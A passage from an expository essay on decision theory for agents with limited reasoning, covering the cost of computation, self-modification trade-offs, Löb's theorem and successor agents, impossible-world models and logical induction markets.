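Taking computation into account also changes what information is worth. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, and somebody offers to sell the agent the first 20. In the standard theory these digits appear to be worthless, because they don't change the probability of any possible secret. But suppose the agent has time to try 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Without the digits, its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so its expected gain is about 95 cents. With them, it is certain to open the safe. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a related paper on game theory, uses the same framework to price the 20 digits.

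Logical omniscience matters more in another of their examples. The agent earns 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100, and an informant offers to reveal the number if the agent can first factor N, the product of two large primes. An agent that knew every consequence of its beliefs would know the factors as soon as it heard N, so the conversation would be worth 99 to it, raising its expected earnings from 1 to 100. The conversation is worth practically nothing to an agent that would need centuries to factor N.

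Halpern and Pass also use the effort of thinking to explain behaviour that looks irrational. People tend to give too much weight to the evidence they hear first. If each piece of evidence takes effort to absorb, it makes sense to stop listening once the next piece is probably not worth that effort, and later evidence then has no effect. Two people who hear the same evidence in the same order can even reach opposite conclusions, if one starts out slightly more inclined to a conclusion and stops listening sooner. In another of their examples, older professors at Harvard who already had a health plan took up a new option much less often than new colleagues did. They may have thought their plan was adequate and that comparing it with the others was not worth the trouble.

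With these explanations, an observer no longer has to attribute a strange desire to everyone who skips a calculation. But the observer can't tell from the choice alone whether a professor who keeps the old plan finds comparing plans tiring or prefers the old one.

### Deciding how long to decide

To apply any of these formulas, the agent has to know what a computation will cost and what it is likely to achieve. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013), which restates the framework, concedes that in practice an agent will not know how long a program will take on a given input. The agent can estimate this, but estimating is a computation too. If the estimate costs 50 cents, the agent should first work out whether it is worth 50 cents. That also takes computation, so an agent that evaluated every computation before performing it would never perform one.

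Halpern and Pass admit that they assume the agent can already assign probabilities to events such as a program finishing within 10,000 steps. They suggest that programs could compute these probabilities along with the acts, but someone still has to choose the program. MacFie avoids this regress by having an analyst outside the model, with unlimited resources, pick the best method for the agent to use, though he grants that no such analyst exists.

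In practice this regress, like the one in the Tortoise's notebook, has to stop at a habit or built-in rule that the agent uses without evaluating it first. Such a rule can still be good, because evolution or training may have selected it, or the agent may have examined it earlier, when it had more time. For example, the rule "give up after ten minutes" is easy to apply and will often do nearly as well as a careful analysis of when to give up.

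A less obvious assumption concerns the agent's estimates of its own future conclusions. In the case of the 80 percent test, the agent expects "prime" with probability 0.56 and "not prime" with probability 0.44. Its own probability would rise to about 0.86 in the first case and fall to about 0.27 in the second. The average of these, weighted by how likely each is, is

0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27 ≈ 0.6

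which is what the agent believes now. Coherence requires this. An agent that knew it was going to be more confident tomorrow, whatever it found, would have no excuse for not being more confident today.

Real reasoners often violate this requirement. Suppose the agent checks a number by looking for factors rather carelessly, so that it nearly always finds none and becomes 90 percent sure that the number is prime. It knows this, but its present opinion is still 0.6. If it judges its future choice by its future opinion, accepting the bet will then seem to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8, which is $6 more than now. By the formula, the agent should therefore pay up to $6 for this careless check, although a perfect answer is worth only $4. The check is actually worth nothing, since the agent will accept the bet with or without it.

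The agent avoids this mistake if it judges everything by its present opinions, including its opinions about how often its checks are right. But then it needs sensible opinions about its own reliability. It can form these for common problems by testing itself on numbers whose factors it already knows. It has much less evidence about whether another month's work on an unusual proof will produce any progress.

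So the theory allows the agent to have incoherent beliefs about the number, provided that its beliefs about itself are coherent. If its beliefs about the number were fully coherent too, it would already know the answer and no computation would be worth anything. This may be a reasonable compromise, but the theory still requires some coherence.

### A faster but less reliable reasoner

None of these computations changes how the agent reasons. An agent might also be able to change its rules of inference, and would then have to decide how much correctness to give up for speed.

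A case of this kind came up in an online discussion of machine ethics. One participant doubted that a machine built only to prove the Goldbach conjecture from the axioms of set theory would have any trouble with questions about what is right. Another replied that logic alone would not tell such a machine how to improve itself, because it would still have to decide when to risk damaging its hardware and whether to adopt a new inference system that might turn out to take longer. The discussion then turned to whether an agent should accept a modification that would make it much more efficient at inferring the facts it needs for good decisions but would add a tiny chance that its reasoning was inconsistent.

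Suppose an agent succeeds at its task 80 percent of the time. A modification would raise this to 90 percent if it works, but it has a 0.1 percent chance of making the agent's reasoning inconsistent, in which case the agent fails completely.

keep the old system: 0.80

accept the modification: 0.999 × 0.90 = 0.8991

An agent that maximizes expected utility accepts. It would accept even with a 10 percent chance of complete failure, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. An agent that valued only correctness, meaning the lowest possible chance of an invalid inference, would refuse. The sceptic in the discussion agreed that this was a real conflict between being logical and being right, and that an agent with enough at stake in being right should choose being right.

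The result depends on how bad the consequences of inconsistency are. If complete failure is worse than ordinary failure, the agent should be more careful. If success is worth 1, ordinary failure 0, and complete failure −L, the modification stops being worthwhile when L exceeds about 99. But an inconsistency need not be a disaster. People who hold contradictory beliefs rarely infer everything that follows from them. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms from which Gottlob Frege had derived arithmetic, and much of Frege's work survived.

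"Valuing only correctness" is also ambiguous. An agent that wanted to prove as many true theorems as possible might welcome a faster system that occasionally failed. The agent that refuses such a system gives absolute priority to avoiding error.

An agent may be offered several modifications, and the risks add up. Suppose each one halves the remaining chance of ordinary failure, so that the success rate would rise from 80 percent to 90, 95, 97.5 and so on, but each also carries the same 0.1 percent risk. The agent should accept the first seven, which bring its overall chance of success to about 99.1 percent. It should refuse the eighth, which would reduce the chance of ordinary failure by only about 0.08 percentage points, less than the risk it adds. So as the agent improves, its desire to succeed gives it more reason to prefer reliability over speed.

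Even a tiny risk per modification is too much over a very long series. If each modification carries a 0.1 percent risk, an agent has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand of them. To have a 99 percent chance of getting through a billion, it would have to keep each risk to about one in a hundred billion. It is hard to see what besides a proof could justify that much confidence. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* objects that nobody needs to plan for billions of changes. Ten improvements of 30 percent each already make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and a system that saves up small changes until they amount to 30 percent loses less than a quarter of its speed. If there are only about ten important changes, a 0.1 percent risk at each leaves a 99 percent chance of getting through them all.

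### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that demands a proof every time runs into a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. They wanted agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents, which would in turn approve further similar agents, but the obvious way to design them fails.

Let T be a consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic and whatever the agent knows about the world. The agent performs an act only if it can prove from T that the act is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that uses the same axioms and the same rule, and perhaps runs a thousand times faster. The agent can't check every act of the successor in advance, because the point of building it is that it will work things out that the agent hasn't. It therefore needs a general argument:

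1. The successor will perform an act only if it has proved from T that the act is safe.
2. If T proves that an act is safe, the act is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent may use only what T proves, and T cannot prove the second step in general, even though the step looks harmless because the agent relies on T for everything it does. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that, for any statement S, T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T already proves S.

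The proof uses a self-referring sentence of the kind that Kurt Gödel invented. Assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Then:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then S".
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then S". It also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. From these two results it proves S.
3. T can formalize the argument in step 2, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
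4. Together with the assumption, this gives "if T proves L, then S", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
5. By step 2, T proves S.

Now let S be "0 = 1". If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. By the same argument, T can prove that its approval of an act would be correct only if it can already prove that the act is safe. The agent therefore learns nothing about acts it hasn't checked, and it cannot approve the successor.

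The agent could add the axiom that everything T proves is true, and then approve a successor that used T. But its own axioms would now be stronger than T, and it still couldn't approve a successor as strong as itself. If it started with ten such axioms stacked on top of one another, each generation would have to give one up, and after ten generations none would be left.

This also matters outside of building machines. A mathematician might find a note in her own handwriting recording that she proved a lemma last week, but without the details of the proof. If she may accept only what she can prove, she can't rely on her earlier work and has to find the proof again. She is in effect the successor of her earlier self, whose conclusions the rule forbids her to take on trust.

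The agent would turn down an exact copy of itself, however well it reasons, even though the argument gives no reason to think that the successor would be unsafe or that T is unsound. This is a strong objection to requiring guaranteed correctness for every act, because an agent that met the requirement could hardly delegate anything or rely on its own past work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some settings, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors.

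An agent that settles for high confidence can at least compare 0.80 with 0.8991. It may be confident in T because generations of mathematicians have used similar axioms without finding a contradiction. This evidence falls short of proof, and the agent still needs a way to turn it into a figure like 0.1 percent. The agent also has to check more than soundness. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that an agent's successors are unlikely to inherit a desirable property on its own, because any argument that they will inherit it relies on other properties of the agent, which they must also inherit. A successor that inherited perfect logic but no interest in using it carefully might soon replace it with something faster.

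## Decision models that admit logically impossible states

An agent deciding whether to test a number for primality gives some probability to the number being prime and some to it being composite, although arithmetic rules one of these out. Savage's framework has no state in which the wrong answer is true, so several philosophers and economists have added such states while keeping the rule of maximizing expected utility.

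### Possible until worked out

In his 1967 reply to Savage, Hacking proposed a weaker standard of coherence that admits logically impossible states. Under this standard, what counts as possible depends on what a person has worked out, so a bettor with ten seconds to think may treat both "even" and "odd" as possible for the millionth digit of pi. After computing the digit, the bettor must rule one of them out.

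The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka reached a similar position in 1975 by thinking about knowledge. Suppose an agent knows a statement when it is true in every world the agent considers possible. If all those worlds are consistent, everything that follows from the statement is also true in them, so the agent is logically omniscient. According to Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), Hintikka saw that a theorist must either accept this result or let some of the worlds be inconsistent. Hintikka called the inconsistent ones "impossible possible worlds". If the millionth digit is odd, a world in which it is even is one of them.

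A decision theorist who takes the second option still has to say which impossible worlds to add and what the agent's acts would lead to in them.

### Entailment as a separate statement

In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than fifty years earlier. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber asks how this could have made Einstein more confident in the theory. Einstein was already certain of the irregularity, and by Bayes' rule a statement with probability 1 cannot change the probability of anything else. Garber answers that Einstein learned that his theory implied the irregularity. A logically omniscient agent would have known this as soon as it thought of the theory.

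Garber therefore gives "A entails B" its own probability. He compares probability theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the statements that matter to the problem. The calculator ignores the inner structure of each statement, and its states are all the ways of marking the statements true or false. The scientist knows what "A entails B" means, but Garber builds only one rule about it into the calculator, which gives probability zero to any state where A and "A entails B" are true and B is false.

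This is enough to evaluate the bet on pi. Let T again be the axioms of arithmetic and a definition of pi. A bettor who is certain of T can assign probability 1/2 to "T entails that the digit is even" and 1/2 to "T entails that the digit is odd". By Garber's rule, "even" and "odd" must each have a probability of at least 1/2, and since they exclude each other, each has exactly 1/2. Buying the $4 ticket is therefore worth $1, as in the original calculation. If the bettor then computes the digit and learns that T entails "odd", the probability of "odd" rises to 1 by Bayes' rule and buying becomes worth −$4.

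Unlike an agent that represents the whole claim about the digit by a single letter, Garber's agent can use a computation, because the entailments connect the digit to arithmetic. It can also use a half-finished computation if someone has added the intermediate result as a further statement.

This approach treats the bettor's ignorance of logic as a belief, a probability below 1 for an entailment that holds. Garber considers this no worse than ordinary ignorance. He thinks it is absurd to call people irrational for not knowing the first prime above a million when nobody calls them irrational for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has. He was writing about evidence, so applying his method to bets requires a further assumption about what the agent wants. The $1 figure is right only if the bettor values money equally in the state where the entailment is false and the state where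 it is true.

Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this kind can explain how old evidence supports new theories, and that the ordinary theory has a simple explanation. The bet on pi doesn't depend on whether Howson is right.

### Deriving impossible states from choices

Garber lets the user choose the statements. Lipman, an economist, wanted the agent's own choices to determine which impossible states a model contains. He imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and otherwise holds $200. Suppose the digit isn't 1. A logically omniscient agent that wants money takes the box. If the person takes the $100 instead, Lipman infers that they think the box might be empty, so a model of this person needs a state in which the digit is 1.

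If every inconsistent state were added to Savage's list, an agent that could bet on any of the first 10,000 digits would have to compare acts over at least 100,000 states. That is a strange requirement, since the change is meant to accommodate agents with limited reasoning. Some of the states would also be odd, such as one in which 200 times 1 is not 200. Savage's axioms would also require the agent to have sensible preferences given any information, even after learning that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*.

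Lipman avoids this by having the agent rank only acts defined on logically possible states. The agent has a separate ranking for each consistent set of statements it might be told, and each ranking represents the agent's preferences after it has thought about those statements as much as it will.

To apply this to pi, suppose the millionth digit is odd and somebody offers the agent a ticket for $4. The ticket may be a winning one, in which case buying it brings a net gain of $6, or a losing one. Both are truly possible. The agent can read one of two labels:

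(L) This ticket loses.

(M) This ticket wins if the millionth digit of pi is even and loses if it is odd.

L and M are logically equivalent given arithmetic, because the digit is odd, so an ordinary expected-utility maximizer must have the same preferences after reading either label. But a real bettor may decline after reading L and buy after reading M. Lipman counts two pieces of information as *recognized* equivalents only if they are logically equivalent and leave the agent with the same preferences. L and M fail this test for such a bettor, so he adds a state in which one is true and the other is not.

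| State | L | M | Result of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing ticket | true | true | −$4 |
| Winning ticket | false | false | +$6 |
| Impossible state | false | true | +$6 |

After reading L, the agent considers only the first state, and buying is worth −$4. After reading M, it considers the first and third states. If it gives them equal weight, buying is worth $1.

On this description the mistake is a belief, because the agent gives weight to a state that arithmetic excludes. Lipman uses the same utility function in every state, so a dollar is worth as much in the impossible state as in any other. He uses a separate, unrestricted function to specify what each act pays there. The +$6 in the last row seems natural, but an observer could also give the impossible state nine times the weight of the losing state and suppose that buying the ticket pays about $1.56 there. The offer would again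 be worth $1 after label M.

This construction works only if the agent has preferences of a particular kind. Lipman says that one piece of information conveys another if adding the second to the first would make no difference to the agent. He proves that a suitable set of states exists only if this relation is transitive, meaning that if A conveys B and B conveys C, then A conveys C. That excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time to think. Suppose such an agent has time to get from "the number is 391" to "the number is 17 × 23", or from "the number is 17 × 23" to "the number isn't prime", but not to do both. Lipman's condition requires that hearing "the number is 391" be enough to tell the agent that the number isn't prime, but the agent runs out of time before it can work that out.

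### A different probability for each situation

Elga and Rayo (2021) point out in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that the same difficulty affects any theory that gives an agent a single set of degrees of belief. A competent speaker should not think "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny". Suppose we require that an agent never give a statement more probability than something that follows from it as obviously as in this example. In a fully written-out proof, each line can be an obvious consequence of the one before. The probabilities then can't fall from one line to the next, so an agent that is certain of the first line must be certain of the last, even if the proof would take hours to read.

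Dropping the requirement altogether creates a different problem, because an agent could then value equivalent sentences differently. It might value "use the second finger from the left" more than "use the fourth finger from the right", although these are the same finger on a left hand playing the piano. A theorist would have to decide which sentence describes the agent's option before calculating what the agent should do.

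Elga and Rayo keep the obvious inferences but give the agent several probability functions, each of which is coherent and applies in a particular kind of situation. They compare two people who are trying to complete an English word that ends in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt" and would confirm at once that it ends in those letters. Only one of them can retrieve it while looking at the blanks. To describe the other, one has to say which information she can use for which purpose. Elga and Rayo put this in an "access table". One for a bettor on 391 who knows the product 17 × 23 = 391 might look like this:

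| Situation | Probability that "391 is prime" is true | Highest price for a $10 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about 391, with nothing else in mind | 0.8 | $8 |
| Asked about 391, with "17 × 23 = 391" in mind | 0 | $0 |

The agent maximizes expected utility using the row that applies. It has to respect obvious connections only between sentences it is attending to. In the case Elga and Rayo work out in detail, these connections come from "and", "or" and "not".

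Thinking brings more sentences to mind. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, Dr Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a long sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence contradicts itself, but Watson at first attends only to the whole and thinks it may well be true. He then considers the parts one by one. At each step he learns more about how they combine and adds this information to every row of his table, until his probability for the sentence reaches zero and he declines the bet. He can also use expected utility to decide whether to think about the next part, but this starts a regress that Elga and Rayo do not claim to have removed.

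None of the states in Elga and Rayo's theory is strictly impossible. Watson's early confidence goes to possible worlds where the sentence is true because words like "and" work differently. Likewise, a bettor who doesn't know that the millionth digit of pi is odd gives weight to worlds where people use "the millionth digit of pi is even" to mean something true. This seems to turn every mathematical mistake into a mistake about language. Elga and Rayo reply that a person's beliefs depend on the whole table and the behaviour it predicts, so no single row shows what the person believes about mathematics. In their theory, an agent who makes a logical mistake has the information but cannot use it in the situation at hand. The mistake is therefore not a false belief in any one row or an odd preference.

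Their basic theory gives the agent the same values in every row, although they mention that a fuller version could let values vary by row too. Under that version, an observer could say that when the bettor on 391 thinks of the product, he remains 80 percent sure that the number is prime and only stops wanting the prize.

### Starting from statements

In Lipman's theory, as in Savage's, two acts that give the same result in every truly possible state count as the same act. That is why the ticket example needed labels. If the terms of the ticket are fixed and the digit is odd, buying it is the same act as giving away $4. Lipman suggests that a later theory might define acts on statements instead. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, start from bets on statements because contracts, insurance policies and experiments describe in words what may happen.

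They suppose that an observer knows from the agent's bets how probable the agent considers each statement. From these probabilities the observer constructs a set of states, a record of which statements are true in each state, and a measure of how likely the states are. If one statement implies another and the agent would rather bet on the first, the agent has failed to see the implication. For example, suppose the digit is odd, so that T implies "the digit is odd". The bettor on pi is certain of T but gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 1/2, so it prefers a $10 ticket on T to one on "the digit is odd".

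Their main example is a well-known psychological experiment about a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and concerned with social justice. When asked to rank statements about her, 85 percent of subjects thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin take a subject who gives 3/4 to "feminist", 1/4 to "bank teller" and 1/2 to both together. Three states reproduce these numbers:

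| Probability of the state | "Feminist" | "Bank teller" | "Bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | true | false | false |
| 1/4 | true | true | true |
| 1/4 | false | false | true |

The last state is impossible because the combined statement is true there and neither of its parts is. The observer can instead keep the logic sound and assume that the subject misjudges probabilities. The subject then gives probability 1/2 to the state in which Linda is both, and only 1/4 to a larger set of states that includes it. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that, for a large class of behaviour, each kind of error can explain whatever the other can. In either case the mistake is a belief, but the observer has to choose whether to call it bad logic or bad judgement of probability.

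The bet on pi can be interpreted in fewer ways. If the logic is sound, no contradiction is true in any state, and Piermont and Zuazo-Garin always give the empty set of states a likelihood of zero. So if arithmetic counts as part of logic, an agent that pays for a ticket on "T is true and the digit is even" must give weight to an impossible state.

An observer might instead treat arithmetic as a background theory that the agent doesn't fully share. Someone who would rather bet that water is above 150 degrees than that it is boiling may be thinking in Fahrenheit rather than Celsius. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin apply this idea to a voting experiment. Each subject voted alongside two computers on whether a ball was red or blue, and won $2 if the majority matched its colour. The computers always voted red for a red ball and sometimes voted blue for a blue one. A subject's vote could matter only if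 the computers disagreed, which could happen only with a blue ball, so voting blue was never worse than voting red. After 40 rounds, 80 percent of subjects still voted red more than 15 percent of the time. These subjects could be reasoning perfectly from a theory that lacks the rule "if my vote matters, the ball is blue".

To infer probabilities from bets in this way, the observer has to assume that the agent wants the prize equally whichever statements are true. If a dollar were worth twice as much to someone when Linda was both a feminist and a bank teller, their bets could look like a logical mistake even if they had made none.

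### How much the extra states can explain

An observer who can freely add impossible states can make almost any choice look reasonable. In one of his proofs, for example, Lipman assumes that the agent's language contains at least one contradiction. He can then give every state the same probability, set utility equal to money, and represent everything else about the agent by the amounts its acts pay in impossible states.

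Suppose a person knows everything relevant and still prefers a gift of $4 to a gift of $10. The proof pairs the true state with an impossible one in which the $10 gift pays −$20 and the $4 gift pays −$8. Across the two states, the $10 gift averages −$5 and the $4 gift averages −$2, so someone who wants as much money as possible prefers the $4 gift. This description fits the person's preference, but it gives no reason to think the person made a logical mistake.

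Lipman considers impossible states no more arbitrary than utilities or probabilities, since a theorist derives all of them from preferences. He requires the agent, whatever it learns, to give some weight to the truly possible states that fit the information, because otherwise almost any preferences would have a representation. The mathematician who dropped a carry can therefore be nearly, but not completely, certain of the wrong parity. Lipman also offers an assumption under which an agent that knows the true state cares only about what its acts pay in that state. If such an agent makes the odd choice of $4 over $10, it must be because it likes $4 better.

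Under a further restriction, the agent recognizes whatever follows from any single statement but may miss what follows from two together. Hacking's man at the library is a good example. He would stay at home if he heard in one sentence that the library shuts at noon on Wednesdays and that today is Wednesday, but he might not if he learned the two facts separately. The impossible state needed to model him contains everything that follows from each fact alone and nothing that requires both. Lipman proves that, under this restriction, every impossible state is a combination of this sort, built from possible states. But the restriction is far too strong to model uncertainty about the digits of pi. If the millionth digit is odd, that fact follows from every statement, so an agent that had been told anything would know it.

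Garber's rule, by contrast, is too weak. He proves that an agent can obey it and still be uncertain about every claim that one sentence entails another, except the claim that a tautology entails a contradiction. Garber welcomes this result because it shows that coherence doesn't require logical omniscience. But an agent who obeys the rule could also doubt whether "it is sunny and windy" entails "it is sunny". Garber concedes that the rule doesn't guarantee that "entails" means entailment, because reading "A entails B" as "either A is false or B is true" also satisfies it.

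Elga and Rayo rule out that doubt about the weather whenever the agent has both parts of the sentence in mind. Their condition can even be too demanding. A card player who is thinking only about "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart", and gives them the usual probabilities, must immediately give exactly 16/52 to "the card is an ace or a heart". The access table creates the danger of explaining too much. If every moment had its own row, the table would fit any behaviour, but it would only list what the agent did. Elga and Rayo want the situations to be fine enough to capture the agent's rational dispositions and coarse enough to describe them systematically, but they have no exact rule for how finely to divide the situations.

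Piermont and Zuazo-Garin accept that an observer can generally find some set of states that fits an agent's bets. They emphasize a test that doesn't depend on which set the observer chooses. An agent that would rather bet on "bank teller and feminist" than on "bank teller" has missed an implication under every set they allow.

These restrictions all concern the agent's logic and do not determine how much it values what happens in an impossible state. Taylor's trade between probability and utility works as well in impossible states as in any others, and using the same utilities in every state removes the ambiguity only by convention. That convention is easy to accept for a bettor who wants money to spend in the actual world, but much harder to accept for an agent that would make bargains to help copies of itself in worlds that logic rules out.

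## Models in which consistency is learned

Models with impossible states describe what an agent has failed to work out at one moment, but they give little guidance on how its opinions should change as it works out more. Two later models are about this change, and both allow an agent to begin with badly wrong opinions about logic, as long as it corrects them over a long series of bets or decisions.

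*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to beliefs. Only a logically omniscient agent could be safe from every Dutch book about mathematics, so the paper's logical induction criterion requires less. It requires only that bettors with limited computing power cannot make the agent's losses grow without limit.

### A market in mathematical statements

One model is a market that sells tickets on every statement of arithmetic. Each ticket pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. The market posts new prices every day, and the price of a ticket is the agent's probability on that day that the statement is true.

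A theorem prover gradually settles the statements. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a deductive process and define it as a sequence of finite lists D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing everything on the previous list. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem with a proof of at most *n* symbols.

In their usage, a world marks every statement as true or false. A world is plausible on day *n* if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and marks everything in Dₙ as true. Many plausible worlds are logically impossible, but the prover hasn't ruled them out yet.

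The bettors, called traders, are programs that place orders to buy and sell tickets each day after seeing the prices. A trader's computing time may grow no faster than a polynomial in the day number, so on day *n* it may run for *n*² or *n*¹⁰ steps, but not 2ⁿ.

To decide whether a trader has beaten the market, we add up its cash and tickets and value the total in every plausible world. Let Tᵢ be the trader's orders on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of everything it holds after day *n*. The trader exploits the market if the set

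{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : *n* = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day *n* }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader never risks more than some fixed sum, yet its possible gains have no ceiling. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Any market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the prover lists the statement on day 30, the trader has risked about $15. From then on, each of its tickets is worth $1 in every plausible world and it gains another $0.50 a day, so the market fails the criterion.

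A trader can also profit from statements that the prover never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys ten tickets on one statement at $0.20 each and ten on another at $0.30 each. Neither statement has a proof, but the prover eventually lists "at least one of the two is true". Together the tickets cost $5, and they are worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world.

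### Closing a gap between two prices

Consider two statements about a digit that the prover will not compute for many years:

(A) The trillionth digit of pi is odd.

(B) The square of the trillionth digit of pi leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8.

A and B are equivalent, by the same proof as for the house number. Suppose the prover lists "A if and only if B" on day 5, when A costs $0.70 and B costs $0.40.

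A trader can exploit this gap with a strategy that Garrabrant and colleagues give for a statement and its double negation. Each day it buys the cheaper ticket and sells the more expensive one, trading a quantity of each equal to the gap between their prices. On day 5 it buys 0.3 of a ticket on B for $0.12 and sells 0.3 of a ticket on A for $0.21. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps $0.09. If the prices never changed, it would gain $0.09 a day forever at no risk.

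Now suppose that the gap halves every day instead.

| Day | Price of A | Price of B | Gap | Trader's gain that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.7000 | $0.4000 | $0.3000 | $0.0900 |
| 6 | $0.6250 | $0.4750 | $0.1500 | $0.0225 |
| 7 | $0.5875 | $0.5125 | $0.0750 | $0.0056 |

The trader's gains total $0.12, which the criterion allows. But the gap has to close fairly quickly. If it were 1/*n* dollars on day *n*, a trader that bought a whole ticket on B and sold a whole ticket on A every day would gain 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + … dollars, a sum that grows without limit.

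The trader doesn't need to predict the digit, but it does need the equivalence of A and B to be established. Before day 5, a world in which A is true and B is false is still plausible. In that world, selling 0.3 of A and buying 0.3 of B loses $0.21, so there would be no limit to how much a trader could lose by making this trade every day.

A trader that has found a pattern can still bet ahead of the prover. Suppose the market gets a new pair of statements like A and B every day, each about a more remote digit, and the prover takes longer and longer to confirm each equivalence. A trader that expects the pairs to be equivalent can limit its risk by betting on one pair at a time and waiting for the prover to confirm it before betting on another. If the price gap in the newest pair exceeded ten cents infinitely often, the trader would collect at least ten cents infinitely many times. So the two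 prices of the *n*th pair on day *n* must approach each other as *n* grows, even though the prover may not reach that pair until centuries later.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy trying to verify results that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proofs. In their version of the story, after Hardy has verified enough of these results, he starts to trust new ones that he is still far from being able to prove.

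### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process some computable market satisfies the criterion, and they give an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm admits one more trader from a list of all polynomial-time traders, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and stops a copy from placing orders that could lose more than its budget. It then adds up all the orders and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

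With one statement and two traders, the search is easy. Let *p* be the price. One trader orders 10 × (0.8 − *p*) tickets, where a negative number means a sale, and has a weight of 1/2. The other orders 10 × (0.2 − *p*) and has a weight of 1/4. Together they order

5 × (0.8 − *p*) + 2.5 × (0.2 − *p*) = 4.5 − 7.5*p*

which is zero when *p* is 0.60. At that price the combined trader doesn't trade, so it can't make a profit.

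This search works only if a trader's orders change gradually as prices change. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". A trader should buy it when its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at any other price, because it is then false. If the trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, there would be no price at which it did neither. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to be continuous functions of the prices, so that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

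### What the criterion guarantees

One usually proves that logical inductors have a property by describing a trader that would exploit any market lacking it. For example, the price of every statement must converge. If a price fell below $0.40 and rose above $0.60 infinitely often, a trader could buy a ticket each time the price was low, sell the ticket each time the price was high, and gain at least $0.20 per cycle.

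The limiting prices are coherent. The price of a theorem approaches $1 and the price of a refutable statement approaches $0. If two statements can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Unlike an agent in Savage's theory, which must be coherent about mathematics from the start, a logical inductor may be incoherent on every day it runs. However, the amount by which it misprices any given statement shrinks to zero.

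Bets on pi are also priced as most people would expect. Let the *n*th statement be that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with *n* that no trader can compute the digit in time. The price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches $0.10 as *n* grows. The proof assumes that the digits look random to the traders, meaning that no efficient rule, even one based on market prices, can pick out statements that are true more or less often than one time in ten. When the prover reaches a digit, the price of the statement about it moves to $0 or $1.

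So a logical inductor treats remote digits much as Yuan's readers do, although it has no rule requiring it to divide its confidence equally among possibilities it can't tell apart. A market that priced these tickets at $0.15 forever would lose money to a trader that kept selling them.

Logical inductors are also calibrated, within limits. If the share of true statements among those the market prices at about $0.80 converges, it converges to 80 percent. But the share may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every statement in a block is equivalent to "a certain remote digit of pi is even". Since nobody can predict these digits, each statement should be priced at $0.50. But after 1,111 statements, the last 1,000 are all true or all false, so at least 90 percent of the statements have turned out the same way.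 An observer who checked the record at that point might conclude that the agent was very bad at arithmetic, although its prices were as good as its computing power allowed.

### What the criterion leaves open

An undecidable sentence is a statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. Since the prover never settles it, both answers remain plausible forever. Garrabrant and colleagues show that its price can't approach $0 or $1. If the price approached $0, a trader with one dollar could buy one ticket when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of tickets for at most a dollar, and in some plausible world each ticket would be worth $1.

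The limiting price must therefore lie strictly between $0 and $1, at least a certain distance from both ends. That distance depends on the length of the shortest program that outputs the statement. The criterion doesn't determine where in that range the price settles, which matters to an agent whose goals depend on such a statement.

The criterion also sets no useful deadline. Suppose somebody had a computable rule that took any statement S and any margin, and named a day after which the price of S would stay within that margin of $1 if S had a proof. We could then find out whether any statement has a proof by running two searches at once:

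1. Look for a proof of S.
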